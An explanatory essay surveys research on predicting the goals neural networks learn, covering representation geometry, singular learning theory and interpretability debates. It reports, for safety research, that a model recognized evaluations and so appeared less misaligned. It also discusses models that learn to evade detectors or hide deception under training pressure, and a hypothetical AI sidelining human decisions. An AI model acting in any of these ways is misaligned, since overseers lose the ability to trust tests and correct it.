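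### The geometry of words and concepts

Theorists have also explained the shapes that related words form inside language models. Researchers had noticed that in a model's activations, the months of the year lie roughly on a circle and historical years lie along a curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives both shapes from how often words occur together. The derivation starts from the earlier theory of word2vec, in which the embeddings follow the strongest patterns in a table of word pairs.

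The key assumption is that the entry for two months depends only on the time between them. January and February should therefore occur together about as often, relative to chance, as November and December do.

A made-up table for the four seasons shows how this produces a circle. The entry is 1 for a season paired with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. Apart from a pattern that is the same for every season, the strongest patterns are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both with strength 0.8. Using them as coordinates puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), which are four evenly spaced points on a circle. The remaining pattern, (1, −1, 1, −1), has strength 0.4. With twelve months, the two strongest patterns are a sine and a cosine, and the weaker ones are faster waves that bend the circle out of its plane.

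Researchers knew about the circles before the theory, but the theory also led to new predictions. Plotting any two of the main directions for historical years against each other should give a Lissajous curve, the looping figure traced by two waves of different frequencies. The theory also predicts how quickly a simple probe's error in reading off the year falls as the probe uses more directions. Karkada and colleagues confirmed both predictions in word embeddings.

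They also found that, in embeddings with a moderate number of dimensions, the circle of months remained when they removed every sentence in which two months appear together. They argue that the time of year affects how often many other words occur, so the rest of the vocabulary still contains the pattern. This is encouraging for a coarse theory because the representation does not depend on a few particular sentences.

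*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the idea to other symmetries. In Bach's chorales, two chords occur together about as often as the same two chords shifted up or down in pitch. Storan et al. used this and a similar symmetry between major and minor chords to calculate where 24 chords should lie in an embedding. The average cosine similarity between the calculated and actual positions was 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match.

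Their theory also corrected an earlier account by other researchers, who had found that language models' representations of stars and other celestial objects lie on a sphere. In five of the seven models they examined, Storan and colleagues found that this sphere is only the first of several sets of wave-like patterns. They also reproduced the sphere, though less accurately, using only the word statistics of four astronomy books.

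The proofs cover word embeddings, and the evidence for large language models is that their representations have a similar shape. A map of the months, like the maze agent's representation of the cheese, is not a goal unless something in the network uses it to choose actions. But the work shows that researchers can sometimes calculate the form of an internal representation from the data alone.

### Measuring how components respond to data

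Researchers have used tools from singular learning theory to look for circuits, reversing the usual order by starting with the theory. The simplest tool is the local learning coefficient (LLC) of one component. To estimate it, researchers let only that component's weights vary and measure how quickly the loss rises. In 2024, George Wang and colleagues tracked this quantity for each attention head in a two-layer language model during training. The heads gradually took on different roles, and the measurements led the researchers to a previously unknown circuit for common multi-word phrases.

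Another tool is the susceptibility, which measures how a component would respond if the training data changed slightly, for example to include more computer code. Retraining the model for every possible change would be expensive. Instead, researchers make many small random changes to the trained weights while keeping the loss low, and calculate

χ = −nβ Cov(φ, ΔL)

Here φ is a quantity measured on the component, such as the loss when only its weights vary. ΔL is the change the new data would make to the loss, Cov is the covariance, and nβ sets how strictly the random changes must keep the loss low. If φ and ΔL tend to rise and fall together, the component is sensitive to that kind of data. Physicists use the same relation to predict a magnet's response to a weak field from its random fluctuations.

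In 2025, Baker and colleagues used susceptibilities to separate the induction heads of a small language model from heads that handle common phrases. *Embryology of a Language Model* mapped susceptibilities during training, showing the known induction circuit taking shape and revealing a previously unknown structure that handles runs of spaces. Wang and Murfet then used susceptibilities to change what a network learns. Besides their bracket experiment, they reweighted the training data of a small language model to make its induction circuit form earlier or later. They therefore predicted a change to a circuit in advance, although they already knew which circuit they wanted to affect.

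Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, apply the same idea to pairs of inputs. For inputs z and z′, they calculate

K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)]

where ℓ is the loss on one input and w stands for the randomly changed weights. If the network handles the inputs with separate sets of weights, the theory predicts a covariance of zero. Adam and colleagues tested this on a transformer trained to do both addition and division modulo 97. Covariances between the two tasks clustered narrowly around zero, while those within a task were much larger. This matches the prediction, but they did not take the network apart to confirm that it has separate circuits for the two tasks.

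When applied to an image classifier, the kernel also grouped pictures into categories such as dogs, birds and vehicles. A useful test for goals would compare ordinary CoinRun levels with levels where the coin has moved. A high covariance between them would suggest that the same mechanism handles both, but it would not show whether that mechanism seeks the coin or the end of the level.

### What a joint forecast of a goal would need

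These cases suggest how the two approaches could together forecast a goal. The five steps below are a construction, and nobody has carried out all of them for one network:

1. State the candidate goals before training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this when they designed mazes with a true goal and a proxy. Elliott and colleagues did it only in part, since they identified the mouse's exact policies after training.
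2. Find a statistic of the data that separates the goals. In the mouse's grid, it is the share of episodes in which the cheese is in a random square. For a language model, it might be how often honesty and user approval call for different answers.
3. Calculate which goal training will favour, and with what probability. The theory of Elliott and colleagues gives a formula, but it requires the complexity of each goal, which they could measure only in trained agents. Brown and Young predicted preferences from training histories, using a model that they had first fitted to other agents.
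4. Forecast how the network will represent its target and use it to choose actions. Kunin and colleagues forecast the features for modular addition, and Karkada and colleagues did so for words. Nobody has derived such a forecast for a goal.
5. Train new networks and test both forecasts. Wang and Murfet trained new networks on their altered bracket data, but they tested which rule the networks followed, not how their circuits represented it.

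The forecast in the fourth step should be at the right level of detail. Forecasting the rotation algorithm would have succeeded for all five addition networks, but forecasting the exact frequencies would have failed for most of them. For the mouse, researchers could forecast whether the cheese's position controls its moves. They could then test the forecast by editing the network's representation of that position, as Mini and colleagues did in their maze agent. The edit should redirect an agent that seeks the cheese much more often than one that heads for the corner.

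The fifth step requires enough runs to test a probability. Distinguishing a 70% chance of heading for the corner from a 60% chance would take more than 25 new agents, though 400 would be enough. That many runs may be feasible for a mouse in a small grid.

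## Which level do researchers want to build on, and why?

Predicting what goal a network learns would require work on data, training dynamics, circuits and behaviour. Researchers disagree about where to start, but the groups overlap and often cooperate. At a workshop in April 2026, Jamie Simon presented learning mechanics to an audience that included interpretability researchers. According to *Statistical Physics for Ambitious Interpretability* (2026), many participants were seeing each other's work for the first time.

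### Learning mechanics and the audit objection

Simon and colleagues argue by analogy with evolution. A biologist can describe an animal's organs in detail without knowing why it has them, and the theory of evolution explains why. The researchers likewise expect a trained network's circuits to make most sense in light of the training that produced them, as the rotation algorithm for modular addition does.

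They also think a theory of training could give interpretability firmer foundations. Interpretability researchers usually assume that features are directions in the activations, that a circuit occupies a small part of the network and matters for few inputs, and that complicated computations consist of simpler ones. A theory might show when these assumptions hold. This would help researchers look for goals, because they will miss a goal that extends across the whole network if they search only a small set of components.

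Simon and colleagues place learning mechanics farthest from the study of goals and concede that it is too low-level to settle questions of meaning on its own. Meaningful categories are hard to describe mathematically. For example, nobody can write down a formula that separates pictures of dogs from pictures of cats, which is why engineers train networks to do it. A goal such as "be honest with the user" is presumably at least as hard to express.

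*Quick Paper Review* doubts that the theory is useful in practice. It also objects that learning mechanics offers no hope of recovering the algorithm in any particular network, so nobody could use it as a rigorous auditing tool. An auditor needs to know whether one particular model has an unwanted goal, and a correct average over many training runs does not answer this.

The objection is right, but a theory could still help an auditor by supplying a base rate. Suppose a test flags 90% of the models that have an unwanted goal and 10% of the models that don't. If 1% of training runs produce the goal, a flagged model has about an 8% chance of having it. If half of them do, the chance is 90%. The test cannot provide the base rate, and no current theory provides it for a language model.

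### Alignment as a choice of data

Researchers at Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to AI safety, start from how developers control a model. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) argues that every alignment technique in use is an ordinary training method with different data. For example, pretraining teaches a model to predict internet text, and fine-tuning for safety teaches it to predict examples of helpful answers. Reinforcement learning can reward correct solutions to mathematics problems or answers that people prefer. If developers influence a model's goals mainly through data, they need to know how data shape its internal structure and how that structure determines its behaviour in new situations.

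The danger is that data may contain patterns nobody meant to teach. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give the example of a very capable AI that learns, from real-world data, that human decisions are comparatively poor. It might then sideline human input without openly contradicting anyone.

Hoogland compares the present situation with the early history of steam engines, which engineers improved by trial and error. In 1817, a boiler explosion on a steamboat at Norwich killed ten people. A House of Commons committee recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron, and also asked for long-term research. Thermodynamics followed some decades later. Hoogland likens today's guardrails to the safety valves, and tests for dangerous capabilities to the pressure tests.

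Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the same history to answer people who think trial and error will be enough for alignment. They accept that trial and error was enough to build today's models, but argue that theory becomes critical for safety when engineers push a technology far outside its normal conditions, as they later did with nuclear reactors.

The comparison also gives some support to the other side, because engineers could fit safety valves long before anyone understood thermodynamics. They could do this because they knew that pressure bursts boilers and could measure it, whereas nobody has a comparable way to measure whether a goal is dangerous. This history is therefore a good reason to look for the right quantity to measure, which might not require a complete theory.

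Other critics think the necessary understanding is out of reach. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues admit this is quite plausible, but reply that sparse autoencoders have already found interpretable structure in large models, and that larger models may be easier to understand if they converge on simpler representations. They also point out that the inside of a star once seemed impossible to study.

A more specific difficulty concerns Hoogland's plan for predicting behaviour in new situations. The plan starts with how a model's behaviour responds to a small change in the training data, then adds higher-order corrections for larger changes. Hoogland notes that physicists seldom have to go far beyond the second order and hopes that deep learning will be similar. This could fail if a goal changes abruptly. As an illustration, let h be the share of training levels that distinguish two goals, and let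 the probability of learning the intended goal be

p(h) = 1/(1 + e^(10 − 1000h))

The probability is about 0.005% when h is zero and 99.995% when h is 2%. Extrapolating from the slope at zero predicts a probability of only 0.1% at h = 2%, and adding the second-order correction raises this to 1%. But the log-odds are linear in h in this example, so extrapolating them gives exactly the right answer. Success may therefore depend on which quantity researchers extrapolate, and the free energies of singular learning theory would be natural candidates.

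### Is a theory of data the missing piece?

Some people think the main gap is in the data themselves. One commenter on *Quick Paper Review* infers this from learning theory's trouble with language models, and compares the theory to the physics of individual neurons. That physics does not explain thought, but it shows how much of the brain's complexity could lie inside cells and how much must lie in how the cells are organized.

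The commenter's argument draws on the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that no learner beats all others on every possible task. If fine-tuning on one task helps with another, the tasks must have something in common with each other and with the pretraining data, but nobody can yet define what. Writing Ruby is obviously closer to writing Python than to designing a jet turbine, but the commenter sees no clear way to derive this from the three tasks' loss functions alone. A theory of goals has the same gap. Before researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure code, nobody had a theory that placed insecure code close to malice.

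The reviewer replies that the same theorems also require the learner to have suitable biases, since a rock does not generalize no matter how much data it gets. Support for this comes from the experiments in which a different optimizer or training objective changed what a network learned. The reviewer also asks why a theory of data should be useful if a theory of learning has not been, and why an adequate explanation must exist at all.

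Simon and colleagues think the field needs both aggregate theories and circuit-level explanation. They ask whether a small set of statistics is enough to predict what a model learns, and whether those statistics change between models or stages of training. A table of word pairs was enough to predict what word2vec learns, but nobody knows what such a table would contain for a language model's goals.

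### Full explanation or practical use?

Interpretability researchers have split into an ambitious camp, which wants to explain networks completely, and a pragmatic one, which wants to solve particular problems. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) makes the ambitious case by comparing two ways to debug a program. A programmer can print a few values on each run or inspect the program directly with a debugger, which often exposes wrong assumptions the programmer had not noticed. Gao expects a mechanistic explanation to help most when researchers cannot tell from behaviour which of two hypotheses is true, such as whether or not a model is scheming. An alignment method is also more likely to keep working on future models if researchers know why it works.

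Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, now runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team and has adopted a pragmatic approach. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) report that they are disappointed with progress towards complete explanations. They recommend choosing a safety problem, finding a task that measures progress on it, and trying simple methods first.

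One of their examples is Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misalignment had dropped to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers understood only a little of the model's internals, but that was enough to partly repair the test.

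A commenter on Gao's essay thinks people can never fully understand a large model because no one can hold all its detail in mind. Answering one question at a time does not avoid the problem, since an answer is certain only if nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but argues that the potential benefits justify pursuing it. The essay also acknowledges that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised for explanations.

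A different weakness of the pragmatic approach is that if developers train a model until an internal detector stops finding bad behaviour, the model may learn to evade the detector. Another commenter on Gao's essay thinks this limits how useful pragmatic methods can become, and that a fuller understanding might be harder to evade. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) adds that if researchers compete with simpler methods on practical results, the work that survives may not produce understanding.

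Nanda and colleagues answer that a practical task can test understanding directly. Researchers can try to find a hidden objective without being told what it is, or use a claimed mechanism to predict the effect of an edit. This answer is especially good for goals, because so few circuit studies have predicted behaviour in advance. Nanda and colleagues also call ambitious research one bet among several, so much of the dispute is about how many people should work on it.

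### Studying dispositions by experiment

Other researchers study dispositions directly. They train models in different ways, measure the behaviour that results, and look for rules that hold in new models. This work led to the discovery of emergent misalignment and to Brown and Young's predictions of preferences in mazes. Its main advantage is that experiments can measure goals without inferring them from weights or circuits, because a goal in the behavioural sense is a pattern of behaviour. A rule can also be useful before anyone knows the mechanism behind it, as Newton's laws were long before anyone understood atoms.

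AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) defends a related top-down approach. It notes that meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. The article recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons, like the persona directions, rather than circuits. It points out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that single components reveal less than how they are organized.

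Purely behavioural research faces the problem of underspecification, which gets worse when a model recognizes tests, as Sonnet 4.5 did. Experimenters can respond by testing their methods on models with known hidden goals, as in *AuditBench*, where behavioural tools did better than internal ones. This result supports the behavioural approach, although the tests have yet to succeed on a goal that nobody planted.

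### Are goals generic or particular?

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the same training recipe nearly always produces the same goal. If it does, a theory of training or data could predict that goal, but if it doesn't, someone has to examine each model. *Interpretability through two lenses* (2025) quotes the physicist Bill Bialek on a similar contrast between physics, which he describes as a search for simple, universal principles, and biology, which he describes as partly a celebration of life's diversity.

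Experimental research also depends on goals being generic, because a rule learned from one set of models is useful only if it holds for the next. Pragmatic interpretability depends on something similar, since its tasks use today's models as stand-ins for future ones. Even Gao hopes that mechanisms recur, so that a full explanation of GPT-1, an early language model, would make GPT-2 easier to explain. An audit of a single model depends much less on whether findings carry over to other models.

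The experiments with random seeds suggest that some goals may be predictable from the training recipe and others not. *Introducing PIRAMID* (2026), which announces a research group applying statistical physics to interpretability, proposes working at an intermediate level. The group's learning theory team considers individual weights too irregular to reason about and the loss too coarse, so it looks for statistics between the two, much as the scale-aware agenda does.

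### Is it enough to read a model after training?

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues distinguish learning to read a model's structure from learning to write it by choosing training data. Hoogland hopes that developers could eventually specify a model's values and work out which data would produce them, as materials scientists can sometimes do with the properties of a material. An auditor only needs to read the structure, because if an audit finds an unwanted goal, the developer can discard the model and train another.

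This works well if unwanted goals are rare, but poorly if they are common. The test described earlier misses one in ten models with an unwanted goal and wrongly flags one in ten of the others. If nine training runs in ten produce the unwanted goal, then out of 100 models, 9 of the 90 bad ones would pass, and so would 9 of the 10 good ones. A developer who kept training new models until one passed would need more than five runs on average, and would still have an even chance of ending up with a bad model. Few developers could afford that many runs for their largest models.

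Forecasting would also matter if a model could do damage before the audit, for example while developers were using it for their own research.

### Is average accuracy enough?

Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of the average case to guarantees about the worst case. This makes sense for choosing a learning rate, where a small error usually reduces performance only slightly, but predictions of the average case may leave out the cases that matter for goals. An AI Frontiers article uses this argument against mechanistic interpretability, saying that a summary short enough for a person to grasp will omit unusual cases, where risks often arise. The argument applies equally to the article's own approach, since a few directions in the activations are also a summary.

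Nanda is more willing to accept incomplete coverage. In a 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he said that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help, as long as other techniques fill in the gaps. Whether this is enough to catch deception depends on whether deception is one of the detectable concepts. If it is, three independent checks would all miss it only once in a thousand times, but otherwise no number of checks will find it. Training a model against the detector could make deception more likely to be undetectable, because training favours whatever the detector misses.
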